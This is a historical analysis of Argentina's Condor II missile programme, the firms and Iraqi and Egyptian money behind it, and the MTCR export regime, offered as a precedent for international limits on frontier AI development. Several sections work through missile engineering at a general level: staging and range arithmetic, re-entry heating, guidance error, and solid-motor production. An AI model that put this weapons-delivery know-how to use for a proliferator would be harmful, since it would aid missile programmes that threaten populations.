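# Argentina's Condor II missile cancellation and entry to the Missile Technology Control Regime

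## The missile export regime and the likeness of launchers to missiles

The Condor II was a two-stage ballistic missile that Argentina developed in the 1980s with European firms and Middle Eastern money. It was designed to carry about 500 kg some 1,000 km. Argentina cancelled it in 1991, before any flight test, and in 1993 joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal group of states that apply common export rules to missiles and missile technology. Brazil and South Africa joined in 1995 on different terms. South Africa had to give up the satellite launcher it was developing, while Brazil kept its own.

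Argentina's case is relevant to whether states might give up frontier AI development (training models at or beyond the current limit of general capability) in return for membership of an international regime and continued civilian use of AI. The answer depends on what the missile bargain was, which in turn depends on the regime's rules and on the fact that a satellite launcher and a long-range missile are nearly the same machine.

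### What the regime is and what it controls

American officials began to worry about missile programmes in developing countries in the 1970s. Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, lists four events that increased their concern: a South Korean missile test in 1978, an Iraqi attempt in 1979 to buy retired rocket stages from Italy, India's test of its SLV-3 rocket in July 1980, and a test in Libya in 1981 by the West German firm Otrag. The concern included civil rockets from the start, since the SLV-3 was a satellite launcher and Otrag was a private company developing cheap launchers.

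France, West Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States opened formal talks in 1983, according to *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, an overview by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. Canada and Japan joined later. The seven countries, all the members of the G7, reached an interim agreement in 1985 and announced the regime on 16 April 1987. The White House (1987) said that a common list of controlled goods would keep any of them from gaining a commercial advantage over the others.

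The MTCR describes itself as an informal political understanding among what are now 35 "partners". It is not a treaty, imposes no legally binding obligations, and has neither a secretariat nor any way of verifying what its members do. Each government decides on each export under its own law. The regime's two main documents are the Guidelines, which set out the common export policy, and the Annex, which lists the goods it covers.

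Category I, the most restricted part of the Annex, covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg to a range of at least 300 km. Space launchers and sounding rockets (research rockets that carry instruments to great heights without reaching orbit) have counted alongside missiles since the first version, the U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987). Category I also covers the main subsystems (single stages, large engines, guidance sets, re-entry vehicles, thrust-steering gear, and warhead arming and firing mechanisms) and the plants that make them. Category II covers propellants, structural materials, flight instruments, test equipment and many other items with civil uses, and governments judge those exports case by case.

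Ozga, citing a Canadian government release, explains that the payload threshold is 500 kg because a state new to nuclear weapons would probably build a crude, heavy one. The range threshold is 300 km because that matched the distances in most of the regional conflicts where such a weapon might be used. A rocket can trade payload for range, so the thresholds are less sharp than they look, and partners are supposed to allow for that when they assess a sale.

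The controls also cover technology, which the Annex of July 1994 defines to include training, consulting and working knowledge as well as blueprints and manuals. The definition excludes basic scientific research and anything already in the public domain.

Governments start from a "strong presumption to deny" exports of Category I items, but may approve a sale on "rare occasions". The exporting government must first obtain a binding undertaking from the buyer's government about use, copying and resale, and must itself take responsibility for keeping the item to its stated use. The MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* have ruled out any transfer of a Category I production plant "until further notice" since 1987, and the MTCR now describes this as the only absolute prohibition in its rules. Even the US memorandum of January 2025, which relaxed the review of launcher exports to some partners, left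 complete plants off limits, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Biden Administration Updates Policy Guidance for the Implementation of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (2025).

The founders wrote the 1987 rules only for missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. In 1992 the partners extended them to chemical and biological weapons, and the revised text, the U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1993), took effect on 7 January 1993. Because chemical and biological warheads fit on small rockets, well below the old thresholds, governments now presume denial for exports of missiles of any range if they judge that the buyer intends to use them to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

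In 1987 the governments had promised particular restraint over Category I transfers. More important for this history, the 1993 revision applied that restraint "regardless of their purpose", so a supplier could no longer treat a civil end use as a reason to relax it. Some had been inclined to do so. According to the RAND analyst Brian Chow, several members came close to selling launcher technology abroad between 1987 and 1989.

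Yet both versions contain an assurance that the Guidelines "are not designed to impede national space programs", as long as those programmes could not contribute to delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction. The MTCR describes launcher technology as "virtually identical" to that of a ballistic missile, so almost any launcher programme could contribute to such systems and fall outside the assurance. The assurance reliably covers only the rest of a space programme: satellites, ground stations, and launches bought from others.

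### What a member gets

Each partner has a seat at the annual plenary and can veto any decision, because decisions require consensus. Italy blocked India's application in October 2015 but allowed it the following June. Partners also share information on licences, refusals and suspicious shipments. Under the regime's "no-undercut" policy, a partner must consult another before selling something the other has refused to sell.

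The regime's partners have expressly affirmed that membership carries "no obligation to supply" technology and no entitlement to obtain it, and the Guidelines do not distinguish between exports to members and non-members. On paper, a new member that asks France for a rocket stage faces the same presumption of denial as a state that never joined. South Africa's foreign ministry (DIRCO) gave its own public the same account in *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, years after the country had joined.

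Ozga found that many applicants believed membership would ease their access to dual-use technology, which has both civil and military uses. In practice, some may have gained easier access. The United States gave them little reason to expect it, since its export law then required end-use guarantees on controlled items from every country except Canada. Other members were more relaxed because they reasoned that a partner shared their concern about proliferation and was a safer customer.

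Membership also offered some shelter from sanctions. A 1990 US law penalised transfers of controlled goods between states outside the regime, and Washington had invoked it six times by the time Ozga wrote. Even so, she listed among the regime's weaknesses that members offered a target state no specific positive incentive to drop a missile programme, and no economic or security benefits. Her evidence suggests that membership improved a government's standing, which it could sometimes use to gain trade, but does not support the idea that members supplied technology in exchange for a state giving up its missiles.

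The Guidelines govern exports, and they do not oblige a member to disarm either. Several founders kept nuclear missiles throughout. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020) suggests that joining can help to legitimise the long-range missiles a state already has, and offers this as a possible motive for India. The demand that a newcomer scrap its own missile came from the admission process. Partners tend to consider whether an applicant would strengthen non-proliferation, whether its commitment will last, and whether its export controls work, and they send teams from four member states to its capital to find out. Any partner can set conditions because each can veto an application, and the United States set out its own conditions for new members in 1993.

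### Why a launcher can serve as a missile

A ballistic missile burns its propellant in the first minutes of flight and then coasts like a thrown stone, so its range depends almost entirely on its speed when the engine stops. On a flat Earth without air, a body thrown upwards at 45 degrees at speed v lands at a distance R = v²/g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². The speed needed for a given range is therefore v = √(gR), which is 1.7 km/s for 300 km and 3.1 km/s for 1,000 km. The curve of the Earth lowers the second figure by about 4 per cent. A satellite in low orbit needs 7.8 km/s, so a rocket that can reach orbit can fly more than fast enough to hit any regional target.

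How much rocket that takes follows from the rocket equation, Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁). Here Δv is the speed gained, vₑ the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the mass at lift-off and m₁ the mass left when the propellant is gone. An exhaust speed of 2.5 km/s is typical of solid propellant. The ratio of m₀ to m₁ is then e raised to the power Δv/2.5:

| Task | Speed needed | Mass ratio m₀/m₁ | Propellant as share of lift-off mass |
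|---|---|---|---|
| Range of 300 km | 1.7 km/s | 2.0 | 50% |
| Range of 1,000 km | 3.1 km/s | 3.5 | 71% |
| Low orbit | 7.8 km/s | 23 | 96% |

The last row shows why launchers have stages. If casing, nozzle and fittings make up a tenth of a rocket's mass, a single stage with no payload has a mass ratio of 10 and reaches at most 5.8 km/s, too slow for orbit. Launchers therefore drop their empty casings on the way up. Three stages that each add 2.6 km/s need a mass ratio of only 2.8 each, and with the same tenth for structure, the whole rocket weighs about 45 times as much as its satellite. A real launcher needs perhaps another 1.5 km/s to overcome air drag and gravity, which raises that figure past 100.

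The satellite this idealised launcher is built to carry weighs 150 kg, or about 530 kg together with the third stage. If a warhead of that combined weight replaced them, the two remaining stages would bring it to 5.2 km/s, enough for a range of at least 2,700 km. A rocket that can orbit only a very small satellite is therefore far over the Category I threshold. The threshold for engines is also low. Category I begins at a total impulse of 1.1 million newton-seconds, which at this exhaust speed takes about 440 kg of propellant.

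*Emerging National Space Launch Programs* (Chow, 1993) cites Indian and foreign reports that India's SLV-3 launcher and the Agni, a missile with a range of 2,500 km, had identical first stages. It also gives a calculation by Gerald Frost, a RAND colleague of Chow's, of how staging affects a missile's range. A mobile, solid-fuelled missile weighing 8,850 kg at lift-off can carry a 500 kg warhead 675 km with one stage. With two stages and the same weight, it can carry the warhead 1,000 km, the range Argentina planned for the Condor II. The second stage adds nearly half to the range, and anyone who builds launchers has to learn the stage separation it requires.

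### What a launcher still lacks

Unlike a satellite, a warhead has to come back down through the atmosphere in working order. Heating rises roughly as the cube of speed, so at a given air density a warhead from a 1,000 km missile heats about six times as fast as one from a 300 km missile. The warhead needs a heat shield and a body that stays stable as it falls, and engineers need a way to test both. They learn little about this from ordinary satellite launches, but much more from capsules that bring film or experiments back to the ground.

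Missiles also need greater accuracy than launchers. A launcher can miss its intended orbit by a kilometre, because the satellite's own motor can correct the error or the error may not matter. A simple missile cannot correct its course after burnout, and an error of 1 m/s in speed at that moment moves the point of impact by about 640 m at a range of 1,000 km. Chow argued that this gap is smaller than people think, because a launcher's guidance should be compared with that of the missiles a developing country already has. The Scud, the Soviet-designed missile then common in the Third World, missed by about 1,000 m at 300 km, and a launcher's guidance could easily improve on that.

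He expected satellite navigation to reduce the error to a few hundred metres. But *The Proliferation of Delivery Systems*, a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, judged that satellite receivers would do very little for the accuracy of ballistic missiles. It also considered accuracy secondary, since a nuclear weapon does not need to land precisely.

The other two differences concern readiness. A launch crew can spend hours filling tanks with liquid propellant, some of which boils away if the launch is delayed. An army wants a missile that it can store fuelled and fire at short notice from a truck, because a fixed pad is an easy target. A launcher that burns solid propellant, as Brazil's did, can already be stored fuelled. Its size is a harder problem to solve, but Chow was not much reassured by this, because even a large liquid-fuelled rocket that is slow to prepare and sits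 on a known pad can threaten a distant city if its owner fires first.

### Could inspectors keep a launcher peaceful?

If inspectors could ensure that a launcher programme stayed civilian, the regime's members could offer launcher technology as a reward for giving up missiles. This idea was modelled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which allows states that renounce nuclear weapons to have reactors, subject to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Chow saw the idea's appeal but rejected it. He wrote for the Pentagon's non-proliferation policy office, whose head, Henry Sokolski, took part in the talks with South Africa over its launcher.

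He first outlined the most plausible scheme, in which inspectors would monitor all critical launcher parts, factories, stores and launch sites, much as the IAEA monitors nuclear material. Members would also accept a ban on flight tests of ballistic missiles beyond an agreed range, such as 300 km. The ban would have to apply regardless of payload, because engineers can learn nearly as much about fast re-entry from a test with a light warhead as from one with a heavy warhead.

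Chow conceded that such an agency could probably stop the diversion of parts about as well as the IAEA stops the diversion of uranium, but he objected that parts matter less than knowledge. The scheme would leave missiles with ranges under 300 km legal, so engineers could apply what they learned about guidance, propulsion and structures from the launcher to those missiles without breaking any rule. They could also test re-entry with capsules from sounding rockets, fly the launcher's stages singly or in pairs, or fire the complete rocket so steeply that it came down within 300 km.

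Chow also compared how much warning other states would have of breakout, the point at which a state stops complying. He estimated that in a well-designed nuclear regime, a state would need 18 to 24 months to extract plutonium from spent fuel, which gives others time to react. For missiles, he put the warning at anything from several months to five years. His example for the short end was Iraq's Al-Husayn, which had a range of 600 km. Iraq first flew it on 3 August 1987 and began firing it at Iranian cities about seven months later, launching 189 between 29 February and 20 April 1988. Western intelligence agencies had dismissed Iraqi talk of such a missile as propaganda.

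The example supports Chow's argument only weakly. The Al-Husayn was a Scud with its range extended, and Iraq already had the Scuds and the crews, so it is better evidence of how fast an army can extend the range of a missile it owns than of how fast a space agency can turn a launcher into a weapon. Chow himself allowed two to five years for ranges well over 1,000 km. He argued that even five years would be little gain, because the state would keep the education it had received in the meantime. He also doubted that anyone would punish a breach, since other governments would see a forbidden missile as a much smaller offence than a forbidden bomb.

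Chow's last argument drew on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its drafters let non-nuclear states have reactors but forbade them "peaceful" nuclear explosives, such as those once proposed for digging canals, because nobody could tell these apart from bombs. Chow considered a space launcher a "peaceful" ballistic missile in the same sense. He concluded that any missile regime that followed the nuclear precedent would ban launchers outright, and that a weaker regime would do harm because its members would feel bound to help any state that joined.

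*Space Power Interests* (Hayes, 1996) collects essays on the idea of a "Rockets for Peace" regime. Two of the contributors, John Pike and Eric Stambler, argued that states build big rockets largely for prestige, and would forgo them in exchange for a real share in the established powers' space exploration. Hayes divided thirteen states with missile potential into ambivalent and hard-core proliferators, and thought such an offer would mean little to the hard core, which did not include Argentina, Brazil or South Africa.

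Another contributor, Joan Johnson-Freese, doubted both camps. She thought cooperation in space did little to spread missiles because states mostly develop rockets on their own, as national projects. For the same reason, she expected them to resist intrusive inspection.

The Office of Technology Assessment gave a reason to tolerate launchers, though it did not propose a safeguards scheme. Governments advertise their space launches, and outsiders who watch them can usually work out the range and payload the rocket would have as a missile. An open launcher programme is therefore less alarming than a hidden missile programme. Outsiders lose this warning once missiles are on camouflaged trucks, where they are exceedingly difficult to track.

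Chow seems right about leakage, since inspectors can count rocket motors but not what an engineer has learned. But his argument is strongest for the question he was asked, whether suppliers should help a state that does not yet know how to build a launcher. If a state has already built most of one, refusing help does not remove the knowledge, and the choice is between a programme that outsiders can observe and a group of unemployed rocket engineers. Chow suggested making the engineers teachers and researchers.

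Chow proposed that the United States and the other launch powers commit to carrying any country's satellites on time and at a reasonable price. By his figures, accepting this offer would cost a country that wanted its own launcher nothing, because a new launcher would lose money even with foreign help. The offer would meet the need for access to space but would not give a country the prestige of reaching orbit on its own rocket, although Chow thought that building satellites would bring just as much prestige.

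## What Argentina was building, and with whose money and parts

Argentina had launched sounding rockets since the 1960s, some with NASA or West German scientists. By the late 1970s it had rocket engineers, a launch range at Chamical in the north-west and experience with solid propellant, but no ballistic missile. In 1978 it came close to war with Chile over the Beagle Channel, and the next year the head of the Air Force, Omar Graffigna, asked for a military rocket as soon as possible.

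For *El origen del misil Cóndor II (1976-1983)*, Blinder (2015) interviewed retired officers and engineers about what followed. The officer who briefed Graffigna recalled telling him that Argentina could build nothing in the time he wanted, that it would take ten years, and that the Air Force would have to buy the technology and know-how abroad. In 1980 the officer toured France, West Germany, Italy and Israel on a civilian passport. He thought the French propellant obsolete and could not agree on a budget with the Israelis, but he reached agreement with Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm (MBB), a West German aerospace company, and SNIA, an Italian company controlled by Fiat. He presented the project to them as peaceful, and remarked to Blinder that suppliers do not know what the buyer later puts on the rocket.

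The result was the Condor I, a single-stage rocket meant to carry 400 kg about 150 km. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI) overview of Argentina's missiles dates the contract with MBB to 1979 and says that it went through Consen, a group of companies based in Switzerland. NTI (2010), a much longer chronology of the programme, dates Argentina's hiring of Consen to 1980, which fits the officer's tour better. Graffigna had signed the secret order that began the project, under the title "Satellite Development Plan", on 10 August 1979.

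### What the Falklands defeat changed

In April 1982 Argentina's military government invaded the Falkland Islands, which Britain held and Argentina claimed. Its forces surrendered in June. France stopped delivering Exocet anti-ship missiles early in the war, leaving Argentina with only five, and Argentine pilots had to fight at the limit of their aircraft's range. The Air Force came out of the war with more public respect than the other services, but it had lost many of its best pilots and, according to an officer Blinder interviewed, more than a hundred aircraft. About fifty Air Force veterans of the war met over 70 days and drew up a ten-year plan that included a much larger missile, the Condor II. West Falkland is some 550 km from Río Gallegos, on the mainland, and Stanley, the islands' capital, is nearly 800 km from it. The Condor I could cover little more than a quarter of the distance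 to West Falkland.

Two retired brigadiers told Blinder that the missile was largely a bluff. One said that the officers wanted to make Britain spend heavily on defending the islands. He thought the weapon made no sense with a conventional warhead, because it would cost about $4.5 million and deliver 450 kg of explosive, while a bomber carries 3,500 kg. So, by his account, the officers let people think the warhead would be nuclear. The other brigadier called the missile a myth that its inventors ended up believing.

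Their arithmetic is correct, and the nuclear threat was empty. A secret Air Force commission had already concluded, around 1981, that the service could not get the enriched uranium or plutonium for a warhead. But they were speaking almost thirty years later, when a bluff was easier to defend than a failure, and a bluff would not have required a propellant factory. After 1984, Argentina also had foreign customers who expected real missiles.

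### The design

The Condor II was to be a mobile two-stage missile about 10 m long and 0.8 m across, weighing somewhat under 5 tonnes. The first stage burned solid propellant, and the designers originally chose a liquid-fuelled engine for the second. Michael Hardin, a former CIA missile analyst whom NTI quotes, traced that engine to an upper-stage engine of the European Ariane launcher. The team later designed a solid-fuelled second stage as well, which Iraq preferred, according to *Badr-2000*, a Federation of American Scientists fact sheet on the Iraqi version.

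Solid propellant makes a missile quicker to fire but harder to aim. A guidance computer can shut off a liquid engine by closing its valves when the missile reaches exactly the right speed. A solid motor burns until its propellant runs out, so the designer has to add a way to cancel the thrust early, such as ports that blow open near the front of the motor. Hardin said the solid second stage added significantly to cost and time, because the engineers had to design or buy new equipment for separating the stages and ending the thrust, and then test it in flight.

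Estimates of what the missile could do vary:

| Estimate | Range | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| NTI, Condor II | 1,000 km | 500 kg |
| CIA, Condor II | 750 to 1,000 km | 530 kg, with a 320 kg warhead |
| FAS, Badr-2000 | about 1,000 km | 350 kg |
| Iraq Survey Group, Badr-2000 | 750 km | not given |
| UN inspectors, Badr-2000 | 620 to 750 km | not given |

The CIA figures come from *Iraqi Ballistic Missile Developments* (1990), a top-secret assessment that the agency has since partly declassified. The Iraq Survey Group was the American-led team that searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. Different definitions may explain some of the disagreement over payload, since the CIA counted the warhead as only part of the load.

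The ranges differ because they describe different things. The design goal was 1,000 km, while 750 km was the least Iraq would accept when it joined. That was five times the range of the Condor I and enough to reach Tehran or Tel Aviv. The UN inspectors were estimating the range the missile would actually have achieved. Gerald Frost's calculation supports their caution. In it, a two-stage missile with the same range and payload weighed 8,850 kg at lift-off. The Condor II was to weigh little more than half that, so it needed a lighter structure or better propellant than Frost assumed.

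The missile belongs in MTCR Category I on any of these figures, but the differences would have mattered to the Argentine Air Force. A missile with a range of 620 km, fired from Río Gallegos, could have reached West Falkland but not Stanley.

The CIA expected half the missiles to land within about 750 m of the target, which is poor accuracy for a conventional warhead aimed at anything smaller than a city or a large base. Egypt looked into fuel-air explosives, which spread a cloud of fuel and then ignite it. A Consen company bought a study of them from a British subsidiary of the American firm Honeywell. The CIA thought Iraq would use chemical and possibly biological warheads.

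### Was it a copy of the Pershing II?

Hardin called the Condor II "a direct derivative" of the Pershing II, the two-stage missile that the United States deployed in West Germany in 1983. If he was right, American technology had leaked to Iraq through allied companies. It could plausibly have passed through MBB engineers who worked on the Condor, because they were also working with Martin Marietta, which made the Pershing II, on a short-range German missile of similar design. It could also have passed through Consen's suppliers, some of which had been subcontractors on the Pershing II.

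The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which compiled the chronology for NTI, put the claim to a missile engineer who knew the Argentine programme. He rejected it, saying that MBB had never worked on the Pershing II and that the two missiles had only "shared ideas on guidance and hardware" in common. He spoke anonymously and may have had reasons to play the matter down.

Still, Hardin's own description fits his claim badly. Both stages of the Pershing II burned solid propellant, while the original Condor II had a liquid-fuelled second stage derived from the Ariane. The Pershing II's most advanced feature was a warhead that used radar to steer itself to the target, and Argentina's defence minister said in 1993 that his country had never achieved a "smart" warhead. The two missiles probably resemble each other because their engineers had learned from the same projects. There is no public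 evidence that Argentina had the American design.

### Who supplied what

More than 150 West European engineers and about twenty companies worked on the Condor II. Consen managed them from Zug, Switzerland, through sister firms in several countries. Consen was largely an extension of MBB, hiring its missile specialists and using its offices. In June 1985 an MBB director, Karl Adolf Hammer, told the Argentine Air Force that political pressure was forcing his company out, and offered to move the work abroad with a team of its experts. He later ran one of Consen's sister firms. MBB has given both 1985 and 1986 as the year it withdrew, but it admitted carrying out a feasibility study for the missile as late as 1987.

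The journalist Alan Friedman's summary of an internal Consen document from June 1987, reproduced by NTI, lists the planned suppliers. MBB was to provide guidance systems and general missile know-how, while SNIA-BPD, the rocket division of SNIA, was to provide the motors and solid fuel. Sagem of France was to supply the inertial navigation system, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to calculate the missile's position. The West German truck maker MAN was to supply the mobile launchers.

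Argentina provided the site and made the solid motors. INVAP, an Argentine state company better known for nuclear technology, made the first motor casings at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia. Conrado Varotto, who ran INVAP at the time and later headed the space agency CONAE, told Blinder that American investigators noticed casings of two qualities and wondered who the second supplier was.

Egypt acted as an intermediary between Argentina and Iraq. Iraq wanted the missile but expected that contracts in its own name would alarm the American and British governments, and Egypt was an American ally. In December 1984 the Argentine Air Force signed agreements with the Consen companies. In April 1985 Raúl Alfonsín, the civilian president elected after the junta fell, approved them by secret decree and authorised the delivery of 44 motors to Egypt, plus four for testing. NTI reports that Argentina had shipped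 12 by 1988. The Air Force kept control of the project under the civilian government.

Alfonsín's decree placed both Condors in the Air Force's "Satellite Plan", and officers still described the Condor II to Blinder as a satellite launcher. Varotto told him that it had been a defence project from the start. The rocket as designed could not have put anything into orbit, which takes about two and a half times its intended speed. Replacing the warhead with a third stage and satellite weighing 500 kg together would have left about 30 kg for the satellite, according to the rocket equation, assuming an exhaust speed of 2.5 km/s and a tenth of the stage's mass for structure. The Condor II could have been a starting point for a launcher, but Argentina would have had to enlarge it considerably to launch a useful satellite.

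### The money

The most commonly cited figure is $3.2 billion, which the American and British press reported in 1987 and 1988 as the value of an agreement signed in Buenos Aires in October 1984. Egypt and Iraq were each to receive 200 missiles and a factory to make more. According to NTI's overview, Iraq agreed to pay just over three-quarters of the cost. The overview also gives a figure of more than $3 billion, but it is unclear whether this is Iraq's share or the total.

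At the brigadier's price of $4.5 million each, 400 missiles would have cost $1.8 billion, so $3.2 billion is believable as the value of a complete programme with development and two factories, but it is not evidence of what anyone paid. The CIA wrote in 1990 that it did not know the exact terms of the deal, but believed that Iraq and Egypt had funded the work in Argentina in return for some of the first missiles and, later, the ability to make their own. It estimated Iraq's investment in all its ballistic missiles at well over $1 billion. One later estimate of Iraq's investment in the Badr-2000 by 1989 is only $400 million.

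The report that Saudi Arabia contributed $1 billion is thinly sourced. It appears in an April 1984 Honeywell memo recording what a consultant to one of the Consen companies had said. When journalists visited the Argentine plant in 1993, the press put its cost at $300 million.

Argentine officials disagreed about whether Iraq had paid. Domingo Cavallo, foreign minister and then economy minister under Alfonsín's successor Carlos Menem, said it had. Ernesto Crespo, who had led the Air Force from 1985 to 1989, denied it. Neither was neutral, since Cavallo wanted the project destroyed and Crespo had built it, but the CIA's account supports Cavallo. There is good evidence that Iraq was the main funder, but the amounts it paid are uncertain.

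### How far it had got by 1990

The factory at Falda del Carmen was the most complete part of the project. It had 45 reinforced-concrete buildings, many of them underground, spaced so that an explosion in one would not destroy the rest. An engineer who worked there told Blinder that BOWAS, a foreign contractor, won the tender and gave the construction work to the Argentine firm Techint. One part of the site made propellant, and another handled assembly, quality control and motor tests. NTI's survey of Argentine missile sites describes the factory as a complete plant for designing and making ballistic missiles.

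The manufacturing process was more advanced than the one used for Argentina's sounding rockets. In the older method, workers slid a finished cylinder of propellant into a tube and filled the gap with silicone, which is harder to do well with larger motors. At Falda del Carmen, workers lined the casing with insulation and poured in the propellant as a paste, straight from the mixer. This method is more delicate but gives better performance. SNIA had sold Argentina the American mixers in 1983.

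Technicians tested the Condor II's motor on the ground in early 1988, successfully by one account. By April 1990 the plant had reportedly produced five prototypes of the missile. When Argentina sent the remains abroad in January 1993, the press counted 14 motors and either 17 or 30 airframes.

Argentina never developed a working guidance system for the Condor II. The project stalled in late 1988 because its engineers could not integrate the guidance system, which tracks the missile's position, with the control system, which steers it. In September 1989 the new head of the Air Force, José Juliá, told American officials that Argentina had a solid-fuel engine and an airframe but no guidance system, and that work on one had stopped months earlier for lack of money. Juliá had an interest in making the missile sound harmless, but the CIA reached much the same conclusion, reporting that repeated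 Argentine attempts at a first flight test had failed, largely because of problems with guidance and control.

No reliable source records a flight by the complete Condor II, though a few reports of flights exist. A Brazilian newspaper wrote in 1991 that the Air Force had successfully tested the missile in April 1989, but an unnamed senior officer later denied it. NTI lists a flight of more than 160 km by a single stage in July 1990, but the news report it cites dates from April 1990, so the July date must be wrong. The rocket in that report may have been an Alacrán, a short-range offshoot of the Condor I that flew from the same base in July 1989.

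Blinder nonetheless concludes from a 1992 book by two Argentine journalists that Argentina had mastered the whole process of building an intermediate-range missile, including guidance and control. His interviewees disagreed about this. A retired officer who had not worked on the missile said the project had achieved inertial guidance and control. But one brigadier said only the motor and some transferred technology existed, and another said the Condor had never existed as a missile.

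The evidence supports the brigadiers' account of the missile, though "only the motor" understates what Argentina had. The engineer recalled that each motor held about 3.8 tonnes of propellant, nearly nine times the amount that puts a motor in Category I. The factory that made the motors was also a Category I item, and production facilities are the only items that the regime's members may never export. Argentina could therefore produce large solid-fuel motors. It had bought this capability from foreigners but could probably have kept using it for some time without them. It did not have a missile and had little prospect of finishing one alone. The US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in April 1990 that the solid-fuel projects in Argentina, Egypt and Iraq all depended heavily on Western technology from Consen. By then Consen was collapsing and the money from Egypt and Iraq had stopped.

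### The motors in Iraq

Iraq started building its own factories in mid-1987. In 1990 the CIA described them as similar to Argentina's and almost identical to Egypt's. It feared that Argentina and Egypt, which had said they were leaving the programme, would continue it through Iraq.

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council sent a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. According to press reports that NTI collected, in August 1993 UNSCOM's inspectors identified three plants identical to those at Falda del Carmen and two rocket motors with serial numbers from the Argentine factory. They concluded that the Badr-2000 was a "technical derivation" of the Condor II.

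Argentina's defence ministry then ended years of official denials by confirming that the two motors came from Falda del Carmen, that Condor "elements" had reached Iraq through Egypt before the Gulf War, and that the factories in Iraq and Egypt were twins of Argentina's own. The minister, Oscar Camilión, still denied that Argentina had helped to build those factories or passed any Argentine technology to Iraq, saying the technology was "fundamentally German". The technology was largely German, but Argentina had made and exported the motors.

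The Badr-2000 never went into production, but Iraq kept some of the equipment. The Iraq Survey Group traced Iraq's interest in a new long-range solid-fuel missile in 2000 and 2001 back to the project. UNMOVIC (2003), the UN body that replaced UNSCOM, reported finding that Iraq had refurbished two large casting chambers left over from the Badr-2000. The inspectors had them destroyed.

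## Why Argentina cancelled the missile

Work on the Condor II had already stopped for lack of money and outside support when Brigadier José Juliá took command of the Air Force in July 1989, according to Busso's *La relación Argentina-Estados Unidos en la post-guerra fría*, for which she interviewed Argentine diplomats and officers. The government could still have stored the missile in the hope of affording it later, which is roughly what the Air Force wanted. Argentina renounced it only in May 1991, after long American pressure and a bitter quarrel among President Menem's ministers.

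### Pressure on the suppliers

In November 1982 President Reagan made it official US policy to control transfers of missile technology, and American officials spent the following years pressing European firms to leave projects like the Condor. The MTCR, founded in 1987, gave them a common standard to hold their allies to. At the regime's first plenary meeting, in Rome in September 1988, its seven members named the Condor II a "project of concern" and agreed to make blocking it a priority.

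Italy is the best-documented case. In January 1988 the State Department asked for permission to brief Italian officials on the missile using material from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. The Italian authorities found four stabiliser fins made for the Condor and, under American pressure, ordered them destroyed. At the end of the year Italian firms still could not deliver fins, and the man in charge of producing them decided to make them at Falda del Carmen instead. In July 1989 Italian police detained nine former employees of SNIA, the company that had supplied the propellant technology. The prosecution failed because Italy had not yet passed its law on such exports when the men did the work. By then, however, the supply had long stopped.

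Busso found that the controls also pushed some of the European firms' work into Argentina at first. In August 1987 President Alfonsín signed a secret decree, 1315, that allowed activities planned for abroad to move there and created a company, INTESA, to carry them out. The Air Force owned INTESA jointly with two firms from the Consen group. An Argentine commodore formally ran the factory, but one of Busso's sources in the foreign ministry said that a German manager was really in charge until 1990.

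Some of the pressure on Consen was violent. In May 1988 a bomb destroyed the car of its director, Ekkehard Schrotz. Suspicion fell on Israeli agents, although an obscure pro-Iranian group claimed the attack. By November 1990 Consen's German missile specialists had retired, which NTI's chronology attributes to bad publicity, government pressure and threats to their safety.

The network's best-known setback came in the United States, where federal investigators began looking into the smuggling of missile materials in 1986. In 1988 prosecutors charged Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born man working in California, with conspiring to export such materials for the Condor programme. He later pleaded guilty to illegally exporting 436 pounds (about 200 kg) of MX-4926, a carbon composite fabric for rocket nozzles. This ablative fabric chars and wears away slowly under the hot exhaust, carrying off heat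 so that the nozzle keeps its shape until the motor burns out.

In September 1989 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told the federal prosecutor that without Helmy and his associates, completion of the missile was "doubtful". Owen Sirrs, who has written a history of Egypt's missiles, went further and concluded that the indictment broke up the Condor network. Both judgements probably overstate the importance of the fabric itself. The agency was advising prosecutors on the harm their defendant had done, and the fabric, a nozzle material, could not have helped with guidance, the problem Argentina's engineers had been unable to solve.

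The smuggling case did more damage through Egypt, which connected Argentina to Iraqi money. President Hosni Mubarak dismissed his defence minister, Abdel Halim Abu Ghazala, over the smuggling. NTI's overview places the dismissal in 1988, but the chronology's more precise date, 15 April 1989, is more likely to be right.

### The partners leave

In 1988 Egypt threatened to stop paying because Consen had fallen behind schedule. Accounts of when it left the project range from that year to September 1989, perhaps because it stopped paying before it formally withdrew. On 19 September 1989 John Kelly, a US assistant secretary of state, told a congressional panel that Egypt had ended its cooperation with Iraq on the missile, but did not explain why.

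Iraq withdrew its funding in 1989. Its war with Iran had ended the previous summer, leaving it short of money at a time of low oil prices. It was still interested in the missile and was building its own factories, so it may simply have needed Argentina less. Consen filed for bankruptcy in Switzerland on 30 June 1989.

Dinshaw Mistry, a scholar of missile proliferation, calculated that finishing the programme without these partners would have cost Argentina at least $6.6 billion. That seems high for developing one missile, since it is about twice the $3.2 billion reported for the whole deal with Egypt and Iraq. It is also about 22 times the roughly $300 million that a senior Air Force source said the service had put into the project. But even if the estimate is too high, Argentina could not have afforded even a small part of it.

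Argentina was in the worst economic crisis that most of its people could remember. Hyperinflation led to food riots in May 1989, and Alfonsín announced that he would leave office early. When Menem succeeded him on 8 July, prices were rising by about 150 per cent a month, and the country was $4 billion behind on payments on its $64 billion foreign debt. Menem needed the goodwill of Argentina's creditors far more than he needed a missile, and the United States had great influence over those creditors.

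### Credit, aircraft and a satellite

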